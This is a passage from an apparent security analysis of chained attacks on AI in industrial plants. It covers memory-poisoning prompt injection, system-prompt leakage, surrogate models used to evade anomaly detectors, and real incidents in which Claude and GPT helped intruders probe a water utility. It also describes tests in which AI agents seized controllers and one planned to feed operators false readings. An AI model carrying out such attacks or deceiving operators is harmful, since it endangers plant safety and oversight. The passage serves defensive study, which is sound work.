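The researchers link this to changes in the model's decision boundary and in the probabilities it returns, which an extraction attack uses. Copies of protected models also resisted misleading inputs better than copies of ordinary ones. For a plant, the change in query numbers would matter less than the principle, because an extraction that would otherwise take two hours of falsified readings would still take about an hour and a half.

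It is unclear whether adversarial training makes extraction followed by evasion easier or harder overall. The attacker gets a better copy, and *Defense That Attacks* is subtitled "How Robust Models Become Better Attackers", but the model the attacker has to fool is also more robust. A test would have to run both steps against an adversarially trained model and compare the result with that for an unprotected one.

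### Injection that stays in memory

Many AI agents keep a memory, a set of notes from earlier sessions that their software adds to later ones. Some also use a retrieval store, a collection of documents that the software searches before the model answers. A prompt injection that gets an agent to write to either one can keep working after the document that carried it is gone. The effect resembles data poisoning but doesn't require retraining a model.

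*Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) divides such an attack into writing, retrieval and use. Suppose a contractor's ticket at the waterworks contains a false rule about pump maintenance. The assistant first has to save the rule. When someone asks about the pump weeks later, its software has to find the saved note, and the model has to act on it. The attack can fail at any of these stages. For example, software that summarises notes before saving them may leave out the part the attack needs, and the search may then return a note without it.

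The design of an agent's memory can remove one of these obstacles. *MemoryDojo* (2026) traces an injected instruction in Letta, a framework for agents with memory. The agent saved the instruction in session 1, in a part of the memory that the software shows the model every time, so no search had to find it. It was still first in the list before session 20. In a second system, Memora, the search returned 12 harmless facts, but the software also added seven linked records, one of which contained the poison. Someone who checked only the search results would have missed it. Because these are individual cases, they show how poison survives but not how often.

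*MemHarmBench* (2026) notes that an agent may save an outsider's instruction as a rule or preference and apply it after the original content is gone. If that happened at the waterworks, the agent could keep following the instruction even after the contractor's ticket was deleted.

A model's refusal doesn't always end the attack. *Bad Memory* (2026) tested two agent systems with four models and found that success rates varied widely between models and attack sequences. Some models refused to carry out a malicious instruction but left it in memory, where a later session or a weaker model might follow it. The agents also edited their own memory files in response to an attack. Some deleted the injected text or added security rules, while others moved the risky instructions to a more trusted location.

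Poisoned memory can affect an agent's actions as well as its answers. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that it can later influence how an agent handles files, runs code and uses tools. None of these studies involved an industrial plant. The closest match in a plant would be an agent that manages work orders, because it has a reason to remember things between sessions and reads text from contractors.

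### Injection that reveals instructions and data

A system prompt often describes an assistant's tools, rules and data, so an attacker who reads it can better plan the next step. System prompts are often easy to extract. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) cites a study of 14,904 custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users configured for particular jobs, in which 92.2% were vulnerable to system prompt extraction. Most of these were presumably built by people with no security training. An assistant that only a plant's staff can query is less exposed than a custom GPT.

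It is harder to show that a leaked prompt makes a second attack possible. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) gives two publicly reported vulnerabilities as examples. In the Windsurf programming agent, an attacker could use what the leaked prompt revealed to misuse a poorly protected tool and steal configuration files. In an email assistant, specially written prompts could expose the system prompt and get around its controls. The Windsurf case links one attack to the next because the leaked information helped with the theft, but the leak and the bypass in the email assistant may be two effects of the same attack.

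A surrogate might also help an attacker rehearse injections, but a poor one can be misleading. For example, an attacker who rehearsed on Pandey and Bhujang's simulated security analyst would have chosen a kind of injection that never worked on the real model.

At the waterworks, an attacker would gain most from leaked information about another model, such as the anomaly detector's inputs, its alarm threshold or an export of its training data. The assistant can only reveal this if someone has given it access. Li and colleagues extracted smart-meter data from their control-room assistant but didn't use it in a second attack.

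### The evidence for each link

| Link | What the first step supplies | What the next step still needs | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning, then injection | A model that follows injected text more readily | A way to place text where the model reads it | Moderate: tested together on language models, but not in industry |
| Poisoning, then data leak | A model that reveals more of its training data or documents | Access to the model's answers | Strong for image and language models; none for plants |
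| Surrogate, then evasion | A private copy for rehearsing false readings | Control of live inputs | The best industrial evidence, from recorded data, simulations and a testbed, but results vary by detector |
| Stand-in model, then poisoning | A better choice of poisoned examples | Write access to training data | Moderate for language models; limited tests of transfer between industrial detectors |
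| Surrogate, then injection | A private copy for rehearsing text | A close enough copy and a way to place text | Weak: a simulated target gave a misleading prediction |
| Injection, then poisoned memory | A false rule or fact that outlasts its source | A later session that retrieves and uses it | Moderate: tested together on AI agents, but not in industry |
| Injection, then leak, then another attack | Instructions, tool descriptions or plant data | A weakness that the information helps to exploit | Strong for the leak; isolated cases for the attack that follows |
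| Adversarial training, then extraction | More informative answers (an unintended effect of a defence) | Access to query the model | Moderate: tested together on image models only |

An attacker may not need any of these links. Smith and Ingram of Sandia National Laboratories argue in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) that ordinary cyberattacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than mathematical attacks on the model, provided the attacker already has access. They note that in early 2024 researchers found more than 100 malicious models on the sharing site Hugging Face that exploited a file format able to run code when someone opens it. An attacker who gets a plant to load such a file controls the computer and can copy or replace the detector.

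A weakly tested link in the table doesn't make the whole chain unlikely if an intruder can get the same result by stealing a password. There may also be links that are well tested but irrelevant, because the access they require would let the attacker do something simpler.

### The probability of a whole chain

If a chain has *n* steps and *Sᵢ* means that step *i* succeeds, the probability that all of them succeed is

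P(*S*₁, …, *Sₙ*) = P(*S*₁) × P(*S*₂ | *S*₁) × … × P(*Sₙ* | *S*₁, …, *Sₙ*₋₁).

The vertical bar means "given that", so each factor is the chance that a step works once the earlier ones have worked. The steps form a chain because this chance may be very different from the step's chance on its own.

A small example with invented numbers makes this concrete. An attacker gets into the waterworks' network with probability 0.5. Without a surrogate of the anomaly detector, they can then manipulate readings undetected with probability 0.2. With a surrogate, the figure is 0.6. If the attacker doesn't try to obtain one, the total is

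0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10.

Now suppose they attempt extraction first, and it works 40% of the time. If it fails, they go ahead without a surrogate. The total becomes

0.5 × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.18.

Extraction nearly doubles the chance of success even though it fails more often than it works. Attacks that used a surrogate account for 0.12 of the 0.18 probability, and attacks that went ahead without one account for the other 0.06. Multiplying only the three success probabilities would give 0.12 and leave out the attacks made without a surrogate.

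The example assumes that extraction carries no risk for the attacker. If operators notice and stop the attacker during extraction with probability *d*, whether or not the extraction would have worked, the total falls to 0.18 × (1 − *d*). This is below the original 0.10 when *d* exceeds about 0.44, so an attacker who expects to be caught about half the time would do better to skip extraction. Recorded data changes this calculation because the attacker can use it to train a surrogate where the plant's operators can't see it.

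Published success rates rarely fit the formula. The injection attack on IT agents by Pasquini and colleagues worked about 90% of the time, and in most settings at least 90% of the false readings in *DeeBBAA* passed the conventional tests. Multiplying these rates gives 81%, but that number doesn't describe any attack that has been tested. The first experiment ended with a bad repair to a server. The second started with an attacker who already had recorded grid data and could alter live meters, and the first provided neither the data nor the access.

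Even attacks that look similar can have different aims. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) separates prompt injection, jailbreaking (getting a model to break its safety rules), extraction of system prompts and leaks of private data. It warns that success at one does not show success at another. Studies also differ in what they count, with some counting single readings and others counting answers or whole attacks, and many report the best result from several settings.

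Multiplying success rates can also give the wrong result when one cause affects several steps. Suppose two attacks each work at 50 of 100 plants. Multiplying the rates predicts that both will work at 25. But if the same 50 plants have poor security throughout, both attacks work at all 50. If the two groups of plants don't overlap, the combination never works. Readers can't distinguish these cases using only the published rates for separate attacks.

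Retries raise the total chance of success, but only up to a limit. If the attacker in the example can attempt extraction twice, and the attempts are independent, the chance of getting a surrogate rises from 0.4 to 0.64 and the total from 0.18 to about 0.23. Even with unlimited extraction attempts, the total can't exceed 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, because the attacker still has to get in and avoid the detector. In practice, a second attempt often fails for the same reason as the first, so the gain is smaller. Poisoned memory is unusual because each later session gives the injected text another chance to work, with no further effort by the attacker.

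An attacker who adapts gains more than one who only repeats a step. They can see which step failed and try another way to do it, for instance by stealing historian data when the detector's owner blocks queries. They can also work around a defence. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) describes a lifecycle in which the owner of a language model alters its answers to protect it, and the attacker rewrites those answers before training a surrogate on them. Fixed probabilities describe neither kind of attacker well. To estimate how likely a chain is to succeed, researchers would have to run the whole sequence against a realistic plant and let the attackers change their plan.

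### Recording a chain in existing frameworks

Three frameworks that security teams use to describe attacks are relevant to a chain like this. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains two of them. ATLAS catalogues attacks on AI systems, and ATT&CK for ICS catalogues what intruders do in industrial control systems. Both group techniques by the attacker's immediate goal, such as gaining access or avoiding detection. The third is the ICS Cyber Kill Chain, which Michael Assante and Robert M. Lee published through the SANS Institute in 2015. It sets out the order of an attack in two stages. In the first, attackers break in and steal information, and in the second they develop, test and carry out an attack on the industrial process.

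The table applies the frameworks to an abstract attack chain at the waterworks. It describes the kind of entry each framework contains rather than naming it, because the names in MITRE's catalogues change between versions.

| Step | ATLAS | ATT&CK for ICS | ICS Cyber Kill Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in a document manipulates the office assistant | Prompt injection | No specific entry, because the assistant is not part of the control system | Stage 1: intrusion |
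| The assistant reveals information about the detector | Leakage of data through a language model | Collection of information, if it comes from the control system | Stage 1: theft of information |
| The attacker trains a surrogate elsewhere | Preparation of a substitute model | No entry, because nothing happens in the plant | Stage 2: development and testing |
| The attacker reaches the plant network | General intrusion techniques, without industrial detail | Initial access and movement between systems | Stage 1: intrusion, for a second time |
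| False readings get past the detector | Evasion of a model | False reports from equipment, whether a person or a model reads them | Stage 2: delivery and execution |
| The process leaves its safe range | Harm outside the AI system, in general terms | Loss or manipulation of control, damage, or loss of safety | Stage 2: the physical effect |

ATLAS gives the most detail in the first three rows and ATT&CK for ICS in the last three. Both cover the false readings, but ATLAS records that a model gave the wrong answer, while ATT&CK for ICS records that a device appeared to send a false report. An analyst who used only one of them would miss either why the alarm did not sound or how the attack affected the equipment.

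The kill chain covers the whole sequence, but it has no separate category for attacks on models. Its order also fits poorly, because this attacker returns to the intrusion stage after starting to develop the attack. Shared terms can also have different meanings. Brodt and colleagues point out that reconnaissance comes before the break-in in the classic kill chain but after it in their version for prompt injection, where the injected text is used to explore the system.

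None of the three has a standard entry for how one step depends on another, for example, that the false readings passed because the assistant had revealed how the detector works. An analyst can explain this in a case description, but someone who searches for the individual techniques will find a list of events without the connection between them. To recognise a chain, incident investigators would have to record what information or access each step used and where the attacker got it.

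## From a compromised model to the physical process

Suppose every step in an attack chain has worked, and the attacker controls the output of one of the waterworks' models. That output is a number, a label or some text, and it affects the water only if something turns it into a command, the controller accepts the command, and the equipment responds for long enough to matter.

An attacker can use a compromised model to affect the physical process in three ways. The model may control equipment itself, its output may mislead an operator who controls the equipment, or it may be a detector that raises no alarm while the attacker changes the process through another system.

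### A model that acts on equipment

An attacker can reach the physical process most directly through a model that already has permission to change settings. The waterworks might use one to adjust the chlorine set point every hour and save chemicals. Jiang and colleagues planted backdoors in their reinforcement-learning controllers. An attacker who did the same to the waterworks' model wouldn't need separate access to the PLC, because the plant is designed to send the model's output there.

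Engineers can still limit the attack by programming the PLC to reject any set point outside a fixed range. The attacker can then only choose the worst value within that range, or make the model change the set point so often that the pump wears out early. The limits have to be in the PLC, because an attacker who controls the optimiser's software can remove any limits set there.

Physical inertia also gets in the way. Suppose the treated water flows into a well-mixed reservoir that holds ten hours' worth of flow. If the concentration entering it changes from *c*₀ to *c*₁, and none of the chlorine decays, the concentration leaving it after *t* hours is

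*c*(*t*) = *c*₁ + (*c*₀ − *c*₁)e^(−*t*/10).

After five minutes the outflow has completed less than 1% of the full change, after an hour about 10%, and after ten hours about 63%. The attacker therefore has to keep control for hours, while the probe upstream of the reservoir shows the change almost at once. Inertia also slows recovery, because correcting the dose does not change the water already in the reservoir. Inertia offers little protection for fast equipment such as a robot arm or a circuit breaker.

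The safety instrumented system acts regardless of the model's output, but it covers only the hazards its designers chose. The one at the waterworks detects gas leaks and would not respond to a wrong dose in the water.

### A model that misleads an operator

If a compromised model can only advise, the attacker depends on how a person responds, and it is probably easier to get that person to do nothing than to get them to act. For example, if the model shows a failing pump as healthy, the pump fails without anyone having to approve an unusual command.

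The operator can check the advice against other instruments, or send someone to listen to the pump. If the advice misleads the operator into entering a dangerous set point, the limits in the PLC apply to that command as they would to one from the model.

Attacks that don't involve AI give some idea of what false information can do by itself. In a series of breaches at US petrol stations, intruders changed the fuel levels shown on operators' displays. Officials reported no physical damage, according to Kaspersky ICS CERT's *A brief overview of the main incidents in industrial cybersecurity. Q2 2026* (2026). The false readings didn't change the amount of fuel in the tanks, and would have caused harm only if someone had acted on them.

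Operators can also keep a process running without their computers. Kaspersky ICS CERT describes a ransomware infection of the SCADA system at a water treatment plant in Minot, North Dakota, in March 2026. Staff ran the plant manually for about 16 hours, and the city reported that the water remained safe throughout. In Poland, an attack in December 2025 shut down a steam turbine at a plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* credits the operators' prompt response with limiting the effects.

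In both cases the staff knew that something was wrong. A compromised advisory model would be most useful to an attacker before staff know this, and these incidents don't show how operators would behave then. The four experiments described below don't show this either, because none measured how operators respond to advice from a compromised model.

### A detector that stays silent

Poisoning or evading an anomaly detector gives an attacker more time but doesn't change the physical process. The attacker still needs a way to do that, such as access to a controller. SCADA systems usually have fixed alarms as well, and people notice physical effects. For example, staff can still notice that food has thawed even if the detector classifies a warm freezer as normal.

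Slow damage is harder to notice. *Baiting AI* (Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack that wears out equipment and spoils the product through small, well-timed disturbances. The attacker uses reinforcement learning to train two cooperating programs, one that decides when to interfere and one that decides how. The work is aimed at water treatment, but the tests ran on a laboratory liquid-mixing system with a real Siemens controller and industrial network equipment.

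The attacker starts with a foothold in the field network, the part of the plant that connects controllers to sensors and actuators. This is a strong assumption, since someone in that position can already disturb the process. The experiment tested whether the attacker could do so without alerting five neural-network detectors.

| What the attacker knows about the detector | Reduction in recall |
|---|---|
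| Nothing about its internals | 17% to 28% |
| Some details | 29% to 69% |
| Everything | Up to 99.95% |

The paper's headline figure is 99.95%, but the top row is closer to an outsider's position, where the detectors kept most of their ability to catch the attack. The difference between the rows measures what an attacker could gain by extracting the detector first. All of these figures concern detection, not how much sooner a valve would fail.

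Pasikhani and colleagues expect the method to transfer best to blending, dosing and filtration, where buffers and ordinary variation hide small delays, and less well to machinery with tight timing. They left out detectors that check readings against fixed physical rules, which might respond differently. AI is both the attacker's tool and the target in this study, and the trained attacker can also be used to train better detectors.

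### From an accepted command to a lasting effect

Many security tests end when a controller accepts the attacker's command. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often that command led to a lasting physical effect. The study connected four commercial PLCs to simulated processes and gave AI agents a harmful goal, such as keeping a tank too full. The simulated plants don't use AI, so it is only the attacker's tool here.

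Each agent started with network access to the PLC, a description of the process, the goal and limited live readings. It was not told which protocol the PLC used, which stored values controlled which equipment, or how the control program worked. It could take up to 100 actions within one hour. Each of five language models attempted all 16 combinations of PLC and process three times, for a total of 240 runs.

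| Stage reached | Runs (of 240) |
|---|---|
| Found the controller's communication service | 191 |
| Read valid data from the controller | 142 |
| Got the controller to accept a change | 141 |
| Changed a value that the process uses | 137 |
| Held the process in a warning state for 5 seconds | 115 |
| Held the full harmful goal for 30 seconds | 75 |

The researchers counted only lasting effects as successes, which gave a rate of 31%. Counting accepted changes would have given 59%. Agents that could read from a controller could nearly always write to it as well, partly because the researchers had deliberately left the controllers writable. The failures came before this step, when agents could not communicate with an unfamiliar PLC, and after it, when the process did not do what they wanted.

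Those later losses depended on the process.

| Simulated process | Runs that changed a relevant value | Runs that held the harmful goal |
|---|---|---|
| Level in a single tank | 34 | 25 (74%) |
| Temperature under feedback control | 36 | 20 (56%) |
| Linked level and temperature | 34 | 19 (56%) |
| Levels in four linked tanks | 33 | 11 (33%) |

A controller keeps correcting the process, so it may undo a change within seconds. In the four-tank system, the agent also had to fill one tank while keeping another within a middle range, and water added to one affected the others. An agent that changed any of the processes too aggressively could set off protective logic.

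That logic responded to extreme values, but some harmful states began just below its limits, and others were combinations of values that it checked only one at a time. Zhou and colleagues stress that these gaps are in their own control programs, not in the vendors' products. The same mistake would be easy to make at the waterworks, because a range limit on each set point does not rule out a harmful combination of permitted values.

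In 90 matched pairs of runs, giving the attacking agents extra information about the process and its control loops raised the share of relevant changes that led to the goal from 44% to 64%. It did not make the controller easier to find or read. Plant data is therefore useful to an attacker even if it doesn't help them gain access.

A simpler interface removed the communication problem but left the physical process about as hard to control. When the researchers replaced the four PLCs with a software controller that used one common protocol, all 60 runs changed a relevant value, but only 30 (50%) held the goal, compared with 55% of the equivalent runs on the real PLCs.

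The models behind the 31% average performed very differently. GPT 5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 runs, and the other four succeeded in between 5 and 15 each. A model's refusal to take part counted as a failure, so some of the lower scores may partly reflect caution rather than inability. No operators intervened in any run, and the study did not measure damage to equipment. Holding a simulated tank too full for 30 seconds is better evidence of physical control than an accepted command, but real harm might take much longer, especially in a process with as much inertia as the reservoir.

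### When the alarm comes too late

Detection helps only if there is still time to act. If a process is a distance *m* from its danger limit and moves towards it at speed *v*, and a corrective action takes *t* seconds to work, then the operators can save it only if

*vt* < *m*.

Abbas, Wang and Xu (2026), in *RISK*, describe a tank in a water treatment testbed that overflows at a level of 100. The alarm is set at 90, but the level has reached 96 by the time anyone responds. The inlet valve takes about 3 seconds to close, and meanwhile the water rises about 1.5 units a second, to 100.5. The tank overflows even though the detector works and the operator does the right thing. If the response started at 95, the water would stop at 99.5.

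RISK is an AI-based auditing program that operators can use to search their own plants for such cases. It reads the control programs, alarm rules, recovery procedures and records of normal operation. A language model then proposes ways an attacker might reduce the margin before the alarm, and the program checks each proposal and runs it on a software copy of the controller.

Abbas and colleagues ran it on three testbeds: a small manufacturing line, a water treatment system and a chemical process. Of 517 validated scenarios, 392 (76%) left the plant unable to recover safely after detection. The recovery procedure could no longer work in 222 of those scenarios and created a new danger in the other 170. In the chemical process, for example, operators cool an overheating reactor and send its gases to a unit that neutralises them. If the attacker has already put the process under enough strain,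 the extra gas can overwhelm that unit.

The program searched specifically for unrecoverable attacks, so the 76% is not the chance that a real attack would be unrecoverable. Two existing attack generators that did not search for such cases produced them only 7% and 8% of the time. Not all of the 392 cases would end in damage. Some could end in a forced shutdown, which is expensive but may be what a safety system is meant to do.

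The researchers also tested two recent attack detectors. Of the attacks each detector caught, 72% for one and 80% for the other were already past the point of safe recovery. These detections still count as successes by the usual measure. An attacker on the third route may therefore need only to delay detection briefly, not prevent it.

The attacker in this study understands the process and can change some of the controller's values remotely, but can't alter the control program, the detectors, the recovery procedures or the safety systems. The researchers also assume that the attacker loses all access as soon as the alarm sounds. This favours the defenders, since a real intruder might keep interfering during the recovery. The researchers' program also found a case in a real fertiliser plant, which the plant's engineers confirmed.

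### Process knowledge as the scarce ingredient

Kaspersky ICS CERT's *APT and financial attacks on industrial organizations in Q2 2026* (2026) notes an unusual number of reports about attacks on control systems and describes many of the attempts as "timid, lazy, or clumsy". The attacks that stood out were carried out by people who understood the machinery.

Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* broadens this observation. Sending a command to a controller has been easy for years, but knowing which commands will break the machine is much harder, and people usually learn that by working in the industry. The article calls this engineering knowledge "the scarce ingredient" and argues that destructive attacks have stayed rare because few of those who want to carry one out have it.

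The main example is a refrigeration plant at an Israeli food producer. In May 2026, its owners called in engineers because the cold rooms were getting warmer. The engineers expected a mechanical fault but found that someone had reprogrammed the controllers, according to Cooling Post's *Cyber attacker targets refrigeration plant*. Profero, the security firm that handled the incident, attributes the attack to Cyber Isnaad Front, which it describes as a front for the Iranian state.

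The plant had an older and a newer refrigeration system. On the older one, the attacker changed operating settings and alarm limits, and engineers restored them the same night. On the newer one, the attacker also erased the controller's configuration and changed control modes in a combination that destroyed three compressors. The engineers needed most of a week to rebuild the system around replacements that didn't match. The attacker had also locked them out of the central controller. No malware ran on the controllers, so the damage came entirely from functions the equipment already had.

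ZionSiphon, malware designed to attack Israeli water treatment and desalination plants, is the opposite case. The security firm Darktrace published an analysis of it in April 2026 and warned that a working version could do serious damage. The version that researchers found could not, because an error in its target check made it delete itself and the parts meant to communicate with industrial equipment were unfinished.

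Other companies thought that even this warning went too far. Dragos' *ZionSiphon* calls the malware a poor attempt to generate industrial malware with a language model and finds almost no knowledge of desalination in it. According to CyberScoop, Dragos concluded that the process names, folders and configuration files the malware looked for were fictional, probably because a model had guessed them. Nozomi Networks' *ZionSiphon* also finds no credible ability to operate against a real plant. DomainTools' *Threat Intelligence Report* calls the design coherent and points to the names of real Israeli plants and a large vocabulary of water treatment terms. These judgements are compatible, because the malware's developers, or their model, knew the words that a desalination engineer would use but not how any particular plant was set up.

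The contrast between the two cases supports the argument less clearly than it seems to. ZionSiphon deleted itself because of an ordinary programming error unrelated to water treatment. Dragos' finding that the malware would have failed even without that error is stronger evidence. Two cases are also little evidence, although Kaspersky ICS CERT adds fast16, malware from 2005 that corrupted engineering simulations, as an example of even deeper expertise.

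Attacks on European supermarkets in October and November 2026 are a better objection. Intruders took over refrigeration controllers and warmed fridges and freezers, to 50°C in one Swedish shop, spoiling food worth millions of euros. Experts blamed controllers exposed to the internet, old software and weak or default passwords, and there was no evidence that AI was involved, according to The Korea Times' *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again. Here's what to know* (2026).

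The attackers probably needed very little knowledge of refrigeration, since food obviously spoils when it gets warm. The first obstacle described above was also missing. As the title of ITPro's *A freezer should never accept an instruction to heat to 50°C* implies, a simple limit in the controller would have blocked the command. Attackers therefore rarely have the process knowledge to destroy protected machinery, but are much more likely to know enough where the harmful state is obvious and nothing prevents it. Even then, thermal inertia and human intervention helped limit the damage. When a butcher in Athens lost control of his refrigeration unit, staff noticed at the start of the early shift, a technician regained control in two hours, and the meat was unharmed.

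### Do AI tools supply the missing knowledge?

Industrial companies use public AI models for more and more engineering tasks, and Kaspersky ICS CERT expects that the knowledge these models accumulate will one day fill the gaps in what most attackers know.

The US contractor Booz Allen reported a test in October 2026 that seems to support this. It built an isolated copy of a manufacturing plant in its Virginia laboratory, with hundreds of devices, real controllers and a robotic arm, and gave AI models eight goals. The models met all eight, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*. For the last goal, a model found the arm, took control of it and moved it. In another run, a model went from breaching the outer network to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. As in PLCBench, AI was the attacker's tool, not the target.

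The models received only the networks' address ranges, with no engineering documents or advice about industrial equipment. Firewalls and network separation slowed the models down, one controller at first refused a stop command, and a local setting blocked a remote motor start, but the models often found another way. One model worked out that it could send commands to controllers while showing operators false information, which would combine the second and third routes without compromising any AI in the plant.

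This is a company's account of its own test, with goals it chose, and Help Net Security gives no success rate per attempt. The models mostly used default passwords and the devices' normal functions, as a skilled engineer could have done. The difference was speed, since one run combined work that had previously taken several specialists days. The models needed a person's approval before any physical action, so the test doesn't show what they would have done unsupervised.

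The four experiments start from very different positions.

| Experiment | Access at the start | Knowledge at the start | What was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Baiting AI* | A foothold in the field network | From nothing to everything about the detector | Controller, network and liquid-mixing testbed |
| PLCBench | Network access to a writable PLC | The process, the harmful goal and live readings, but not the controller's setup | The PLCs, with simulated processes |
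| RISK | Remote access to some controller values | An understanding of the process; the auditing program also has the plant's documents | Three testbeds and one plant, with attacks run on a software controller |
| Booz Allen | Outside the network perimeter in at least one run | Network address ranges only | Controllers, network and a robotic arm |

An attacker has to know how to communicate with the controller, how the process will respond, and which state will cause damage. AI helps with these kinds of process knowledge to different degrees. In PLCBench, agents often worked out the first two by trying small changes and watching the results. Zhou and colleagues therefore call an attacker's lack of such knowledge "eroding friction" and warn against relying on it as a barrier.

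But the researchers told the agents which state to aim for. In the refrigeration attack, the most important knowledge was that a certain combination of settings would destroy the compressors. Booz Allen's experiment didn't test for such knowledge either, since moving a robotic arm doesn't require knowing which movement would wreck a production line. These experiments are good evidence that AI can find a way to a given physical state, but much weaker evidence that it can choose a damaging one.

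That should not be very reassuring. Textbooks explain how compressors fail, so a language model may well be better at general engineering than at the details of a particular plant. ZionSiphon, with its convincing vocabulary and invented plant details, fits this pattern if Dragos is right about how it was written. Its developers seem to have guessed those details in advance, whereas the agents in PLCBench could correct wrong guesses through a live connection to the controller.

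That makes access more important. An attacker without it still has to obtain plant details from stolen documents or from people, and capable groups do this. SANS's summary of Dragos' review of 2025 reports that attackers invested in understanding how industrial environments work. An attacker with live access can replace some of that study with trial and error, but this leaves traces. In PLCBench, GPT 5.5 needed a median of 38 actions in its successful runs, and nobody was watching for failed connections or odd changes. In a monitored plant, some of those actions might reveal the attacker before the process had changed enough to matter.

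## What real incidents show

The experiments described so far gave the attacker some of what the attack required, such as a foothold in the network or a copy of the plant's data, which real intruders have to get themselves. Public reports describe intruders who stole plant data, changed values in controllers and probably used injected text to get into a software company, but no reported incident combines all three. In the industrial cases, AI was at most a tool the intruders used, not their target.

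### Monterrey: a route towards the controls

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown intruder broke into nine Mexican government bodies and stole large amounts of data. One victim was the water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area. The security firm Gambit Security recovered a large collection of material from the campaign and asked Dragos to help with the part that concerned the utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 files, most of them attack scripts that AI models had written.

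The intruder used Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion, write the tools and fix them when they failed, and OpenAI's GPT models to process the collected data and write up the results in Spanish. The main program Claude wrote was 17,000 lines long and relied entirely on publicly known techniques. A separate program for controlling compromised machines went from a basic version to a professional one in two days.

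The intruder had shown no interest in industrial equipment when they got into the utility's office network in January. They asked Claude to explore the network, and it found a server running an industrial gateway, software that passes data between the control systems and the office. Claude identified the gateway's purpose without being given any background on industrial systems and assessed it as a valuable target. It then researched the vendor's documentation and tried a long list of likely passwords, but none worked. Dragos found no evidence that the intruder reached the control systems.

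AI was only the attacker's tool here, since the attack did not depend on any AI at the utility. It mainly helped by showing the intruder that a control system was nearby. Help Net Security argues that this kind of recognition supplies "exactly the ingredient" whose absence has kept such attacks rare. That seems too strong, because Claude identified a server but then failed to get past its login page, whereas the attacker who wrecked the Israeli refrigeration plant knew which settings would destroy a compressor.

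Dragos says Claude identified the gateway within hours and that a person would have taken much longer. The comparison is a judgement from experience, because nobody ran the same intrusion without AI. Dragos sells the kind of network monitoring it recommends in response, but it doesn't exaggerate the threat. It says it has not seen attackers use AI to disrupt industrial processes and that the models added no new industrial capabilities. It published these conclusions by early May 2026, before the advisory on Siemens controllers and Booz Allen's laboratory test.

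The evidence for the Mexican intrusion is unusually good for a case of this kind because the attack left a forensic record. Check Point Research (2026) contrasts it with an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Independent researchers disputed that disclosure because it contained no technical traces they could check. Who carried out the Mexican intrusion is less clear. Check Point Research describes a single operator who wanted money, and Dragos found no overlap with any group it tracks. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, connects the intrusion with activity reported in June 2026, so the intruder may have remained active after February.

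### The advisory on Siemens controllers

The intruder in Monterrey never got a command to a controller. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026) describes intruders who got further, using AI-generated scripts to read data from controllers in the United States and write data to them. The targeted models include safety controllers.

The agencies think the intruders were testing their methods on particular controller models and studying the plants so that they could cause disruption later. The advisory lists possible consequences ranging from lost production to injuries, but it reports no actual disruption. It also names no victim and doesn't give the number of controllers the intruders changed. As the PLCBench tests showed, a changed value often has no lasting physical effect.

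The agencies say AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time needed to write such scripts. The advisory offers no comparison to support this, but a separate campaign gives some idea of what intruders can do without AI. Since at least March 2026, a group that US agencies believe is linked to Iran has connected to exposed controllers in water, energy and government facilities. Help Net Security reports that the group used the vendors' configuration software and did not need to exploit a security flaw. The FBI found that the group had copied project files from the controllers and falsified data on operators' screens.

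The campaign without AI reportedly went further than the one with it, because the attacker chose the numbers that operators saw. AI may have let less skilled people attack controllers, or let the same people attack more of them, but the advisory doesn't measure either effect. Benny Czarny, who runs the security company OPSWAT, accepted in Infosecurity Magazine that AI makes the problem more urgent but argued that plants should first stop giving attackers a path to critical systems. The magazine also connects the advisory with earlier warnings about Iranian hackers, although the advisory names no country or group.

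The stolen project files are the closest these campaigns come to model extraction. TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* cites a Dragos report that several unrelated groups now map control loops and steal configuration files and alarm data. An attacker could combine such files with recorded measurements to build a surrogate of a plant's anomaly detector, much as Erba and colleagues did with recorded traffic. Neither article mentions anyone doing this. The groups seem to want the information because it shows them how to disrupt the process directly.

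### fast16: wrong answers from trusted software

fast16 is malware from 2005 that contains no AI, but it did what an attacker might want from a poisoned model. It made software that engineers trusted give wrong answers. SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026) was the first public analysis of it.

The malware waited until someone opened one of a few specialised simulation programs, then altered the program's calculations in the computer's memory. Symantec's *Fast16* later confirmed two of the targets, LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, which engineers also use for work such as car crash simulations. The tampering began only in full-scale simulations of explosions. Symantec concludes that the developers almost certainly wanted to sabotage nuclear weapons research.

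An engineer who doubts a result can repeat the calculation on another computer. Fast16's developers seem to have expected this, because it also spread to other machines on the same network, where it would produce similar errors. An old copy of an anomaly detector kept as a reference is also an unreliable check if an intruder can reach it.

It is not known whether the sabotage worked. Help Net Security writes that engineers saw "no sign anything was wrong", but Symantec is more cautious. The malware changed only some of the output values, so an expert might have noticed that the altered values didn't fit the rest. Symantec also found that the malware's developers had added support for an older version of a simulation program after a newer one. One possible reason is that a suspicious user had gone back to the older version and the attackers adapted. The malware covered up to ten versions,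 which suggests the operation lasted for years.

fast16 is a precedent for attacking a process upstream, through the information people use to make decisions, long before anything reaches the equipment. It is a weaker precedent for data poisoning. The malware had to be running whenever an engineer started a simulation, whereas a poisoned model keeps its fault after the attacker has left. It also required a detailed understanding of weapon simulations, which Symantec calls very unusual for 2005. Someone who contaminates a historian with crude attack records needs much less knowledge, although the result is also much less precise.

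### Injected text in the software supply chain

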